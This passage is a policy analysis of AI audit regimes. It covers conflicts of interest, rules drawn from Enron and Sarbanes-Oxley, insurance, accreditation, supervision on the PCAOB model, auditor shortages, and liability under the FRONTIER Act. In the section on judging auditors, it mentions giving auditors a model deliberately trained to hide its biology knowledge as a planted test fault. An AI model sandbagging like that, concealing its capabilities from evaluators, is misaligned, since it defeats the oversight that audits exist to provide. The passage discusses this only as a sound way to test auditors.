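Evidence from other industries also suggests that auditors report fewer problems when the audited company pays them, though the effect can be much smaller. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories in 66 countries that supplied multinational companies. Auditors reported 8 per cent fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the multinational did. They reported 4 per cent fewer when someone on the team had audited the factory before. An average audit found 6.5 violations, so these differences are about 0.6 and 0.3 of a violation.

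The study was observational, so factories that paid for their own audits might have differed in other ways. Short and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing audits of the same factory over time. The effect of payment was probably smaller than in Gujarat because the multinationals decided which factories to audit, so a factory had less power over the auditor even when it paid. If that is right, preventing a developer from choosing its auditor matters more than preventing it from paying the auditor.

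Even when the average effect is small, individual cases can be disastrous. In 2012, a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan, a few weeks after auditors certified that the factory met a respected standard for working conditions. Some of the workers were trapped behind locked exits and barred windows.

Harvard Business School's *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring* summarises a wider review of such research. The review found that auditors are more lenient when they have a long relationship with the client, can sell it other services, face more competition, take payment directly from it, or have less training. Hadfield and Clark rely on competition to keep private regulators efficient, but it also gives a client more firms it can threaten to switch to.

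Credit rating agencies show how a client's money can change judgments, even inside a single firm. A company that sells bonds usually pays an agency to rate how safe they are. Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies gave high ratings to many bundles of risky debt that later collapsed. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of one agency where the team that monitored existing ratings judged these bundles more accurately than the team that dealt with clients. The gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades, so some people at the agency had seen the problem. Another study they cite compared an agency paid by bond sellers with one paid by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by sellers had more business at stake.

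Enron's collapse is the standard warning against auditors selling consulting to the companies they audit. The energy company went bankrupt in December 2001 after years of hiding debts and overstating profits in accounts that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Andersen had also done internal auditing for Enron, and several of Enron's finance staff had come from Andersen. When Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the Enron work.

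Enron provided less than 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide income, so it was in the firm's financial interest to refuse to sign off on Enron's accounts, even if the chance of exposure was very small. But the partners in Houston depended on Enron far more than the firm did, and the firm let them make the decisions. Andersen's audit business collapsed within a year. An AI audit firm with five clients would depend heavily on each of them, so its head office would face the same pressure as the Houston partners.

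### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, largely in response to Enron and similar scandals. Besides creating the accounting oversight board, it made four main changes to the relationship between auditors and their clients:

- Auditors can no longer sell most kinds of consulting to companies they audit, including bookkeeping, the design of financial systems and internal auditing.
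- A committee of independent directors hires, pays and oversees the auditor, instead of the managers who prepare the accounts.
- The partners in charge of an audit must hand over to somebody else after five years.
- A firm cannot audit a company whose chief executive or top finance officers worked on that audit for the firm during the previous year.

The company still pays the auditor. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, wanted to make companies change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not adopt this. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed private auditors' incentives.

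The White House accord copies the idea of a committee of independent directors. Such a committee helps when a manager wants to hide a problem from the board. It helps less when the whole company benefits from a false declaration, because the directors have a duty to the company and may own its shares. A rival state would have little reason to see the directors as neutral.

### Removing the auditor's other interests

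A ban on financial ties beyond the audit fee is the easiest remedy to adopt, and AI auditing should have one before consulting becomes a large part of auditors' business. A rule that neither side may have a "financial interest" in the other covers shares, but a court might not apply it to a consulting contract or free computing. Auditors may also use a developer's own models to read its documents, and a large discount on those models would then be a gift. A good rule would list these cases, as Sarbanes-Oxley lists forbidden services.

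Forbidding payment by result is also sensible, but it does little by itself, because the reward for a lenient report is usually next year's contract, and neither side has to mention it. The rule should also allow a bonus like Gujarat's, which a third party paid for accuracy rather than for a favourable answer.

Cooling-off periods restrict moves between auditors and the companies they audit. An auditor might have to wait a year before joining a company they have audited, and a former employee might have to wait two years before auditing their old employer. These rules could leave too few auditors, because few people can do this work and AI companies already employ many of them. Barring people only from auditing their own former employer would reduce the shortage, since somebody who had just left Google could still audit OpenAI. That person should sell any Google shares first, because a bad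 report on OpenAI could raise the value of those shares.

Regular rotation of auditors brings in people who have not grown used to a company's excuses. Short and colleagues recommend it for factory audits. Rotation is expensive at a frontier developer because each new team must learn the company again, and a new team may miss things the old one would have caught. It also leaves the main incentive in place, since firms waiting their turn still want the developer to choose them. Replacing a third of the team each year would bring in new people without losing everything the old ones had learned.

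### Taking the choice away from the developer

A government could assign auditors itself, which would remove the reward for leniency but give officials a power they might misuse. An administration that disliked a company could send it a hostile auditor, and an administration that wanted to reassure a foreign rival could send a friendly one. Choosing auditors at random from a list of qualified firms, as Gujarat's software does for pollution audits, avoids much of this problem, though officials would still control who got onto the list.

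When the US Justice Department places an outside monitor in a company, the company proposes three names and the department picks one, as the interviewer explains in CCR's *Interview with Neil Getnick* (2024). Under the same arrangement for AI audits, the government could screen out an obviously unsuitable auditor, but a developer could propose three lenient ones. It would be better for the government to name three qualified firms and let the developer reject one, for example because that firm had recently worked for a competitor. The government would then choose between the other two at random.

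With *pooled fees*, the developer also no longer pays the auditor directly. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a fund, run by an independent nonprofit, that would select and pay the assessors. Philanthropists could contribute alongside companies. The plan cites Enron as an example of the financial entanglement the fund is meant to prevent.

Critics can reply that the industry would still be paying, and that companies could stop contributing to a voluntary fund if they disliked its work. A compulsory levy would solve the second problem. It would not have to be large. At $5 million an audit, six companies would need to provide a total of $30 million a year. The FRONTIER Act already makes large developers pay fees to cover the cost of registration, so Congress would be extending a familiar method.

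Paying for audits through a levy on the whole industry gives developers a shared interest in cheap and undemanding audits, but it stops an individual developer from punishing its own auditor by withholding payment. A developer can still delay access, so the auditor needs a legal right to access and someone to complain to.

Assigning auditors to developers and paying them from pooled fees seems the best of these remedies for AI. This combination directly addresses the reasons lenient auditors win business, and the Gujarat trial offers some evidence that it works when somebody also checks the auditors.

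### Making an insurer pay for mistakes

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay in AI Frontiers, argues that developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers under current proposals for independent verification organizations (IVOs). It instead proposes compulsory liability insurance, because an insurer would assess a developer's risk and lose its own money if that developer caused harm.

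The insurer would examine a developer before agreeing to cover it. A careless developer would pay a higher premium, and one that nobody would insure could not operate. An insurer that was too lenient would lose its own money when a claim came in. Insurers have sometimes done this well, and LawAI gives fire insurance as an example. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours but gets no reward for that. An insurer that covers most of the street, however, saves money on every house it covers.

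Insurance against a catastrophe is much harder to price than insurance against house fires. Suppose one developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster, and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance. A fair premium for full cover would be $1 billion a year for the first and $100 million for the second. But the first developer would have a 98 per cent chance of going 20 years without a disaster, and the second a 99.8 per cent chance, so after 20 years without one, the insurer would still have almost no evidence of which developer it was dealing with. A manager at the insurer who charged each of them $100 million a year could win their business, collect bonuses and retire before anyone discovered that the first developer's premium was too low.

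No private insurer could pay for a $1 trillion loss. If the law required $10 billion of cover, the insurer would bear only 1 per cent of that loss. It would still want to make the disaster less likely, but it would have no financial reason to care whether an accident cost $10 billion or $1 trillion.

Some insurers are already reluctant to cover much smaller AI risks. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked for government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by chatbots and AI agents, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. Another insurer, Mosaic, said the technology was too much of a black box. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers cannot see which models their customers use or whether the claimed safeguards exist. Insurance against hacking took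 about 20 years to mature, and insurers still never developed a good way to check their customers' security.

An insurer would therefore need an auditor too. This is a reason to combine the two ideas, because an auditor hired by the insurer has a client that wants to hear about problems. But the developer would still choose the insurer, and might choose the one whose auditors looked least closely.

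Other proposals try to find more money or better-informed judges:

- **Government cover.** Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory scheme in which developers above a computing threshold pay the government a fee for each training run, priced by risk. This could cover losses that no private insurer can, but a fee on each run would also give developers a new reason to hide one.
- **Catastrophe bonds.** Investors put up money and receive regular payments, but lose some or all of the money if a defined disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that regulators could make developers issue such bonds. The bonds would spread the loss among many investors, though those investors would face the same shortage of evidence about rare disasters.
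- **Shared liability.** Each developer would pay part of the cost of a catastrophe that another one caused. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) expects this to make developers watch one another and perhaps set up a mutual insurance fund, as many large American law firms have done. Competitors understand the technology better than any insurer, but they could also use the arrangement to learn each other's secrets.

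All these schemes check whether a developer is likely to cause expensive harm. A government that wants to vouch for a declaration needs to know whether it is true, which is a different matter. An insurer could happily cover a developer that had secretly trained a large model, if it thought the model was safe. To make the insurer care about the declaration itself, the contract would have to require a payment if someone proved the declaration false, even if nobody had suffered any harm. (What an injured person can recover from the auditor is a separate question of liability.)

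### What the present rules require

Like Illinois, the FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill, bans mutual financial interests and payment by result for its annual compliance audit. It leaves the Under Secretary of Commerce to set the detailed conflict-of-interest rules for the more demanding IVO assessment.

| Remedy | Compliance audit (FRONTIER Act) | IVO assessment (FRONTIER Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on financial interests | Yes | Left to the Under Secretary's rules |
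| No payment by result | Yes | Left to the Under Secretary's rules |
| Assignment by government | No | No, the developer picks a licensed firm |
| Pooled fees | No | No |
| Rotation and cooling-off | Not required | Not required, but the rules could add them |
| Repeat checks | Not required | When the Under Secretary orders them |

The Under Secretary's rules would have to make IVOs report their funding and revenue and check their staff and leaders for ties to the industry. Whoever signs each report would also certify that the IVO had no conflicts of interest. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how independent IVOs were and recommend changes.

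These protections are better than those in Illinois, but an IVO that must show it is independent of the AI industry to get its licence may then earn all its income from that industry. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes IVOs, calls a rival OpenAI proposal the weakest of three because developers would hire their own auditors instead of using government-licensed evaluators whose financial independence is protected. Fathom is right that licensing helps, but under the FRONTIER Act the developer would still choose and pay one of the licensed firms.

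The White House accord has fewer protections than either. Avani Desai, the head of the audit firm Schellman, complains that it does not define who may do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. As she points out in *Schellman CEO* (Desai 2026), two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One of them could hire the firm that designed its controls.

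Desai has an interest in this argument, because Schellman sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain business from stricter requirements. The criticism is still correct, since the accord leaves these matters to the companies. Desai's interest shows more in the choice of remedies, which include minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent quality review. These would all be useful, but they would let developers keep choosing and paying firms such as Schellman.

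If the FRONTIER Act passes, the Under Secretary could move closer to the Gujarat system without waiting for Congress to change who pays. The bill lets the Under Secretary order extra assessments and doesn't require that the IVO the developer hired carry them out. So the Under Secretary could pick a second firm at random each year to repeat part of the first firm's work at every large developer. The bill doesn't say who would pay the second firm, so the Under Secretary should settle that in the licensing rules. Otherwise the second firm might have to charge the developer.

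## Who licenses the auditors, and are there enough of them?

Choosing an auditor at random from a list works only if the firms on the list are competent, and so far almost nobody is drawing up such lists for AI. In September 2026 California passed a law (SB 813) under which a state agency will designate independent verification organizations (IVOs) that can show expertise, independence and documented methods, though no developer has to use one. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes both laws and concludes that neither the criteria nor the institutions for accrediting AI evaluators exist yet.

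### How accreditation works

The United Kingdom Accreditation Service is Britain's single national accreditor of testing laboratories and certification firms, while the United States has several private accreditors.

Accreditation bodies follow ISO/IEC 17011, an international standard. A firm applies for accreditation in a particular kind of work. Assessors read its procedures, check that its staff are qualified and impartial, and watch them work with a real client. If the firm passes, the assessors return at least every two years and fully reassess it at least every five. They can suspend or withdraw the accreditation if the firm's work gets worse.

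The firm itself must meet a standard that depends on the work it does. No single standard covers all three claims in the invented declaration:

| Standard | Who must meet it | Closest use in an AI audit |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratories | Running the biological-weapons test |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies, which often rely on professional judgement | Checking the controls on model weights |
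| ISO/IEC 17065 | Bodies that certify products, processes or services | Certifying one version of a model |
| ISO/IEC 17029 | Bodies that verify statements, such as a company's greenhouse-gas figures | Verifying the training-run claim |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that certify AI management systems | Certifying the company's procedures |

These standards don't specify how dangerous a model may be or which test to measure it with. Kalkar and colleagues point out that an evaluator can apply a method correctly even when the method can't support the conclusion. A laboratory might run a biological-weapons test correctly and get the same score every time, even though the score had little to do with whether the model would help a terrorist.

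The US nuclear regulator faces a similar problem with computer models of reactor accidents, and in its guidance it recommends comparing their predictions with experimental data. The nearest equivalent for AI is a *human uplift study*, which measures whether people do better at a task with an AI model than with, say, an internet search. Accreditors would need many of these studies, on harmless tasks, to learn which cheaper tests predict uplift.

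### What a management certificate shows

A company can already get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a mostly procedural standard for managing AI. It must adopt a policy, assess impacts, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the firms that issue these certificates.

The certificate covers how the company manages AI, and the certifier does not have to test how dangerous a model is. Suppose a company's policy requires a biological-weapons test before every release and a vice-president's written decision on the result. The newest model scores far above the danger threshold, but the vice-president approves the release, writing that competitors have released similar models. A certifier might well find that the company had followed its procedure, since the standard lets the company set its own objectives. A government could treat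 the certificate as a sign that the company is reasonably well organised, but the certificate would not directly support any of the three claims.

### The accounting board

People who want somebody to supervise AI auditors usually point to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the US Congress set up after the Enron scandal. It is a nonprofit corporation funded by compulsory fees on public companies and brokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints its members and approves its budget.

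An accounting firm must register with the board before it can audit a public company. The board inspects firms with 100 or more such clients every year, and smaller ones at least every three years. It publishes a report on each inspection, and it can fine firms or bar them from auditing.

The inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, often the riskier ones, and read the files to see whether the auditors had enough evidence for their opinion. They don't redo the audits. If the evidence was seriously inadequate, they list the audit in Part I.A of their report. The firm's deficiency rate is the share of its inspected audits listed there.

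The PCAOB's (2026) report on Deloitte explains that a deficiency does not necessarily mean the client's accounts were wrong. An auditor who approved the value of a warehouse's stock without visiting would have a deficiency even if all the stock was there. A clean inspection doesn't prove that the accounts were right, either. Because inspectors favour risky audits, the deficiency rate also doesn't measure the share of all the firm's audits that are deficient.

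The combined deficiency rate for the Big Four (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers) fell from 26 per cent in 2023 to 20 per cent in 2024 and 8 per cent in 2025, according to *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Flook, 2026). BDO and Grant Thornton, the other two firms in the same set of reports, had rates of 34 and 33 per cent. The PCAOB's rate for all the firms it inspected was 39 per cent in 2024. If smaller firms really do worse work, that is discouraging for AI, where many of the auditors are small and new.

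The Big Four's improvement may not be real. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) notes that the SEC had recently replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 28 to 5 per cent in a single year. The four firms' reports were dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. The essay suggests that some firms may have persuaded the new board, or the SEC, to remove findings, but describes this as speculation because the law keeps the process secret.

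The firms may have improved, because their combined rate had already fallen the year before. But an outsider can't tell better auditing from more lenient inspection, and a rival state deciding whether to trust American supervision of AI auditors would have the same difficulty. Penalties have also fallen. BriefGlance's *Auditor Enforcement Drops 33% in 2025*, a summary of a consultancy's report, puts the total from the SEC and the board at $17.9 million in 2025, down 66 per cent. The board imposed nearly all of its share before its chair resigned that July.

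### An auditor of AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues want a similar nonprofit for AI. A government would approve its standards, and the nonprofit would inspect auditors and could fine them or withdraw their accreditation. It could pay more than the government does, which matters when AI companies are trying to hire the same people.

One proposal would let several governments appoint and remove this body's board members, so that no single government controls it. This would prevent a single administration from replacing nearly the whole board, as the SEC did at the PCAOB. Congress might object to letting foreign governments help supervise firms that see American companies' secrets. The FRONTIER Act would leave licensing to the Under Secretary of Commerce, so a new administration could change the policy quickly.

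Brundage and colleagues would also accredit individual auditors. A basic certificate would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and auditors could add endorsements in subjects such as biosecurity or information security. A firm could get its own accreditation based on its certified staff and quality controls. People without certificates could still do limited technical work, which would help bring in graduate students and other academics. Kalkar and colleagues add that a firm's approval should cover only particular kinds of work. This seems right, because a firm that is good at testing a model's knowledge of biology may not know how to search a data centre for hidden chips.

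In the meantime, auditors can follow voluntary standards. One is AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators. According to Brundage and colleagues, it covers disclosure of the evaluator's identity, the scope of the work, limits on access and restrictions on publication. These disclosures would help readers notice weaknesses in an evaluation but would not correct them.

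More technical guidance comes from NAAIMES, a network of government AI institutes in nine countries and the European Union. It includes the United States, Britain and Japan, but not China. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to decide exactly what they want to measure before they start, consider whether the model saw the questions in training, try to bring out the model's full abilities, and check automatic grading against human grading on a sample of answers.

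This is good advice on a narrow subject. The document covers ready-made tests with automatic grading, mostly of what a model can do. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, most of the special problems of testing AI agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, human uplift studies, and how to interpret the results. An auditor could follow all of it when checking the test claim and still not know whether a low score meant the model was safe. The network intends to give particular attention to agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

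### Judging auditors when disasters are rare

A government can't judge auditors by what happens to the developers they approve, because catastrophes are too rare. An insurer has the same problem, since it learns almost nothing about a developer's risk from 20 years without a disaster.

Forensic laboratories use proficiency tests, which can give results much sooner. A tester can slip a simulated case into an analyst's ordinary work without the analyst knowing. Kalkar and colleagues propose doing the same with AI evaluators where feasible. A supervisor could arrange for a developer to remove an approval from the log of weight copies, or to label a small training run as customer traffic. The supervisor could also give the auditor a model that researchers had trained to hide its knowledge of biology.

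If a good auditor finds 90 per cent of such planted faults and a poor one finds half, a test with ten faults is enough to tell them apart fairly well. A supervisor who required an auditor to find at least eight would pass the good one 93 per cent of the time and the poor one 5 per cent.

Testing auditors with planted faults has two weaknesses. Someone at the developer has to help plant the faults and might warn the auditor. The planted faults may also be easier to find than those a determined company would hide, so a good score shows that an auditor is competent but not that it would catch a clever fraud.

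A supervisor could also send two auditors to the same developer and compare their reports. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, and having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. A repeat audit could catch a fault that the first auditor did not record, which the PCAOB's inspections could miss.

Two separate lists of faults also give an estimate of how many both auditors missed, by a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose one auditor finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second auditor found half of the faults on the first auditor's list. If the 10 it found are also half of all the faults, there are about 20 in total. The two lists together contain 16, so both auditors missed about 4.

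This estimate is too low if both auditors tend to overlook the same things, a real danger in AI. Kalkar and colleagues warn that evaluators and developers' staff often know one another socially and share ideas about which risks matter. A supervisor should therefore pair auditors with different backgrounds, such as a team from a security firm and a team of academics.

### Which audits should a government do itself?

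*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines how public and private bodies divide the work in nine auditing systems, including those for aircraft, nuclear cybersecurity, medical software and company accounts. Public bodies tended to do more where the possible harm was severe, the risks were uncertain, checking was expensive and the information was sensitive. Private firms did more where there were too many items for officials to examine, as with radio devices.

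One proposal for AI would leave three kinds of work to private firms under public supervision: audits of how a company governs itself, most security audits, and standard black-box tests. Government bodies, or experts the government appoints, would be directly involved in grey-box and white-box tests for the most serious risks, such as those to national security.

The study describes how industries divide the work but does not measure which division works best, so it is only a reasonable starting point. If the US government followed it, officials would help test the model's knowledge of biological weapons, because a proper test needs deep access and the results are sensitive. A private firm could check the weights claim, unless that check counted as one of the sensitive security audits for which Stein and colleagues make an exception. They mention audits of computing only in passing, but the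 training-run claim closely fits their conditions for audits by public bodies, since it is important, hard to check and involves many commercial secrets.

Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU could need hundreds of auditing staff, with up to a dozen auditors gathering evidence on a single threat. They call these estimates rough, and based them on an American industry that was worth $25 billion in 2024 and is much bigger now.

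The government would need far fewer staff to supervise private auditors than to do the audits itself. If auditing one developer takes ten people four months, and the government repeats a quarter of that work at each of six developers every year, it would need 60 person-months a year, or five full-time staff. Licensing, inspections and investigations would require more people, but a few dozen in total might be enough.

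Those few dozen people would need to be highly skilled. In the industries that Stein and colleagues studied, a public body that supervised private auditors could rely more on generalists. That would be harder in AI, which lacks accounting's detailed rules. An inspector must judge whether the auditors tried hard enough to get dangerous answers out of a model, which is difficult for someone who has never tried to do so. The government therefore needs at least some staff who could do the audits themselves.

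Such people are easier to recruit and train if the government also tests models. But Kalkar and colleagues argue that the body that approves auditors should not conduct evaluations, because doing both creates a conflict of interest. An agency that had tested a model and declared it safe might not welcome a private auditor's report that it was dangerous. The simplest answer is to have separate agencies for testing and licensing, and let staff move between them.

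The United States already has a testing agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has voluntary agreements with five developers, according to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*. The draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would also have made CAISI the main licensing body for auditors.

### Are there enough auditors?

*Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reports that too few people have the skills to staff a demanding system of IVOs, and that training more may take longer than many people realise. Exact numbers are hard to find. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were still asking AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for an analysis of how many auditors there were and how good their work was.

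At an estimated dozen auditors per threat, covering biological weapons, hacking and loss of control at the six companies that signed the White House accord would take up to 216 people. If each audit lasted four months and the teams then moved on to another company, 72 would be enough. For comparison, METR has six people inside Anthropic, and Apollo has six inside OpenAI.

The shortage is worse for some kinds of work than for others. From 2028, the Illinois audits will mostly check whether companies have kept their own promises. Accounting and consulting firms already employ many people who do similar work, though they would need technical help. Desai, whose firm sells AI assurance, argues that technical evaluators understand how models behave, while assurance professionals know how to examine controls and evidence, and that neither background is enough to assess everything. The scarcest people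 are probably those who can bring out a model's hidden abilities or trace a company's computing, and AI companies want to hire them too.

Funding is also unevenly spread among assessors. The $71 million recently committed to METR would pay about 140 people for a year at an assumed $500,000 each, so METR probably has more trouble finding people than paying them. Many other assessors are small, and Tech Policy Press describes their funding as "brittle".

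Politics could shrink the supply of auditors further. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI. A licensing body that rejected everyone with such ties would probably lose many experienced evaluators. Licensing almost no one without them would worsen the problem of shared blind spots.

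The accord doesn't define who counts as an auditor, so the six companies can still meet their deadline of 31 December 2026. The shortage of auditors is more likely to produce shallow audits than missed deadlines. Demand will also keep growing, since dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

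A shortage of auditors also makes them harder to discipline. If three licensed firms each audited two developers and the government revoked one firm's licence, two developers would have no auditor, and the remaining firms might not have the staff to take them on. Officials would therefore hesitate to revoke a licence. Accounting has a similar problem, because the Big Four firms audit companies that make up about 80 per cent of the American stock market by value.

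Smaller penalties would help. Kalkar and colleagues suggest making an auditor redo unsupported work at its own expense, and barring it from new assignments after serious or repeated failures. The government could also license new firms for one narrow task at first, such as checking access logs, and widen the licence as they showed they could find faults planted to test them. Brundage and colleagues take some encouragement from product-testing laboratories, which multiplied once there was enough demand. But those laboratories had decades to develop their methods, and the Illinois audits start in 2028.

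## Who is liable when an auditor's statement is wrong?

A shortage of auditors makes shallow audits more likely, and a shallow audit can lead to a false attestation. Suppose an independent verification organization (IVO) carelessly tests the public version of a model, which refuses most questions about pathogens, and then confirms the invented declaration's claim about testing the model for biological weapons risk. The government repeats the claim to another state. A year later, somebody uses the model to help make a weapon, and 200 people die.

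The law treats four questions about this separately:

- What does the auditor owe the developer, its client?
- What does it owe outsiders who relied on the report, or whom the weapon harmed?
- What does the developer owe if it misled the auditor?
- What happens to the government that repeated the false statement?

### What accountants owe to outsiders

An auditor owes its client reasonable care, but their contract often limits the damages the auditor must pay. A developer that sued its auditor would have to explain why it hadn't noticed the mistake, since it knew its model better than the auditor did. If the developer's managers had lied to the auditor, many courts would reject the claim.

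Outsiders have a harder time holding an auditor liable. In the leading American case, *Ultramares v Touche* (1931), the accounting firm Touche, Niven had certified the balance sheet of a rubber importer, Fred Stern. It supplied 32 signed copies, knowing that Stern would show them to banks and other lenders. The balance sheet showed a net worth of more than $1 million, but Stern was insolvent and its managers had falsified the books. A lender called Ultramares had relied on the certificate, and a jury awarded it about $187,000 for the accountants' negligence.

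New York's highest court overturned the award. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared that one careless slip would expose accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". But he let Ultramares go back to trial for fraud. An auditor who certifies accounts without really believing them commits fraud, and a jury may infer that lack of belief from very careless work. Many American states have since relaxed the rule on negligence a little, so an auditor can owe a duty to a limited group it knew would receive the report.

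Britain's highest court reached a similar result in *Caparo v Dickman* (1990). Caparo bought shares in an electronics company, Fidelity, and then took it over, relying on accounts that showed a profit of £1.3 million. Caparo alleged that Fidelity had lost more than £400,000 and that the auditors should have noticed. The judges held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty, because the law required audits to help shareholders as a body supervise the managers, not to help anyone decide whether to buy shares. To establish a duty, a claimant had to show that the harm was foreseeable, that its relationship with the auditor was close enough, and that a duty would be fair, just and reasonable.

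Under either ruling, a foreign government would struggle to sue an American AI auditor over a false attestation. If the auditor wrote its report for the Commerce Department, the foreign government would be an outsider, as Ultramares was. An engagement letter that named the foreign government as an intended reader might change this, but the auditor's lawyers would probably strike the name or ask for a much higher fee.

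Ultramares and Caparo had lost only money, and courts are more willing to protect people who are physically injured. In *Hanberry v Hearst* (1969), a California court let a woman sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* magazine, which had put its seal of approval on the shoes she slipped in. The families of the 200 people killed by the weapon could make a similar argument against the IVO. A judge might still hesitate, because a bad AI audit could endanger almost anyone, not just the buyers of a product.

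### The breast implants and the ferry

Two European cases show what can happen when a private certifier approves something dangerous.

The French company PIP filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of approved medical gel. European law required a private certifier to approve the company's quality system. PIP hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland, which visited eight times between 1998 and 2008. PIP's founder later told investigators that his staff had hidden the evidence from TÜV. The company collapsed in 2010, so women seeking compensation turned to TÜV.

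One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV in Germany for €40,000. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had read PIP's invoices and delivery notes. Her case went to the EU Court of Justice (C-219/15), which ruled in 2017 that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the implants or read business records. But a certifier with evidence that a product might not comply had to take all the steps necessary to do its job. The Court accepted that the certifier's role was to protect patients, but left each country to decide when patients could claim damages.

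Schmitt then lost because Germany's highest civil court found that TÜV had not breached its duties. In 2020 the same court accepted in another case that a careless certifier could, in principle, be liable to patients. In France, a commercial court found TÜV liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed that ruling in 2015, and the highest civil court overturned the appeal ruling in 2018. The Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV negligent in 2021, eleven years after PIP collapsed.

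The PIP case suggests that what counts as careless will largely depend on the licensing rules for AI auditors. An auditor that missed a hidden training run could say it wasn't required to count the company's chips. If the rules listed the required steps, such as testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, an auditor that skipped one would have no such excuse. Since the PIP case, the EU has required certifiers of the riskier medical devices to make a surprise visit at least once every five years.

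The other case tested whether a private certifier shares the immunity of the state it works for. RINA, an Italian firm that inspects ships, had certified the ferry *Al Salam Boccaccio 98* on behalf of Panama, whose flag the ship flew. The ferry sank in the Red Sea in 2006, and more than 1,000 people died. When survivors and relatives sued RINA in Genoa, the firm claimed immunity because it had acted for a sovereign state, which foreign courts generally cannot judge.

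In 2020 the EU Court of Justice ruled (C-641/18) that a certifier acting on a state's behalf can claim immunity only if it used public powers, meaning powers that private parties don't normally have. RINA, the certifier in the case, had worked for a fee under a commercial contract with the shipowner and had checked the ship against rules that others had set. The Court left it to the judges in Genoa to decide whether RINA had used public powers.

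An American IVO would be in much the same position. The government would license it, but the developer would pay it, and only the Secretary of Commerce could restrict a model. An American law giving the IVO immunity wouldn't bind European courts. If the weapon killed people in Italy, an IVO with offices there might face a lawsuit that American victims could not bring at home.

### The immunity in the FRONTIER Act

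Section 5(q) of the FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill, would give licensed IVOs this kind of immunity. An earlier discussion draft of the bill also shielded them from liability, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

If an IVO had a licence when it assessed a model, nobody could sue it under federal or state law for losses connected with "the materialization of a catastrophic risk" of that model. As in Illinois, the threshold for a catastrophic risk is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage.

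The only exception is for death or serious physical injury that the IVO caused by *wilful misconduct*. The bill takes its definition of that term from the PREP Act, a law that protects companies and health workers who supply vaccines and other products in a health emergency. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The PREP Act and COVID-19, Part 1* (2022), the defendant must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, known that this had no legal or factual justification, and disregarded a known or obvious risk so great that the harm was highly likely to outweigh the benefit.

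The victims would have to prove all of this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. They could not demand the IVO's documents until the judge had ruled on any request by the IVO to dismiss the case. Freedom-of-information requests would not help, because the bill exempts the assessment reports and supporting material. The victims would therefore have only a redacted report to draw on when describing what the auditor was thinking.

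An IVO that followed its obligations under the bill and the Under Secretary's rules and recommendations could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. One of those obligations is not to knowingly make a material misrepresentation, so an auditor that lied about something material could not use this defence.

The drafting has some odd results:

- A corrupt auditor would be safe from lawsuits if nobody got hurt. Suppose it took a bribe to approve a model that then carried out a cyberattack and destroyed $20 billion of property. The exception covers only death and serious injury, so the owners could not sue. Prosecutors still could act, because the immunity covers claims for loss and not crimes.
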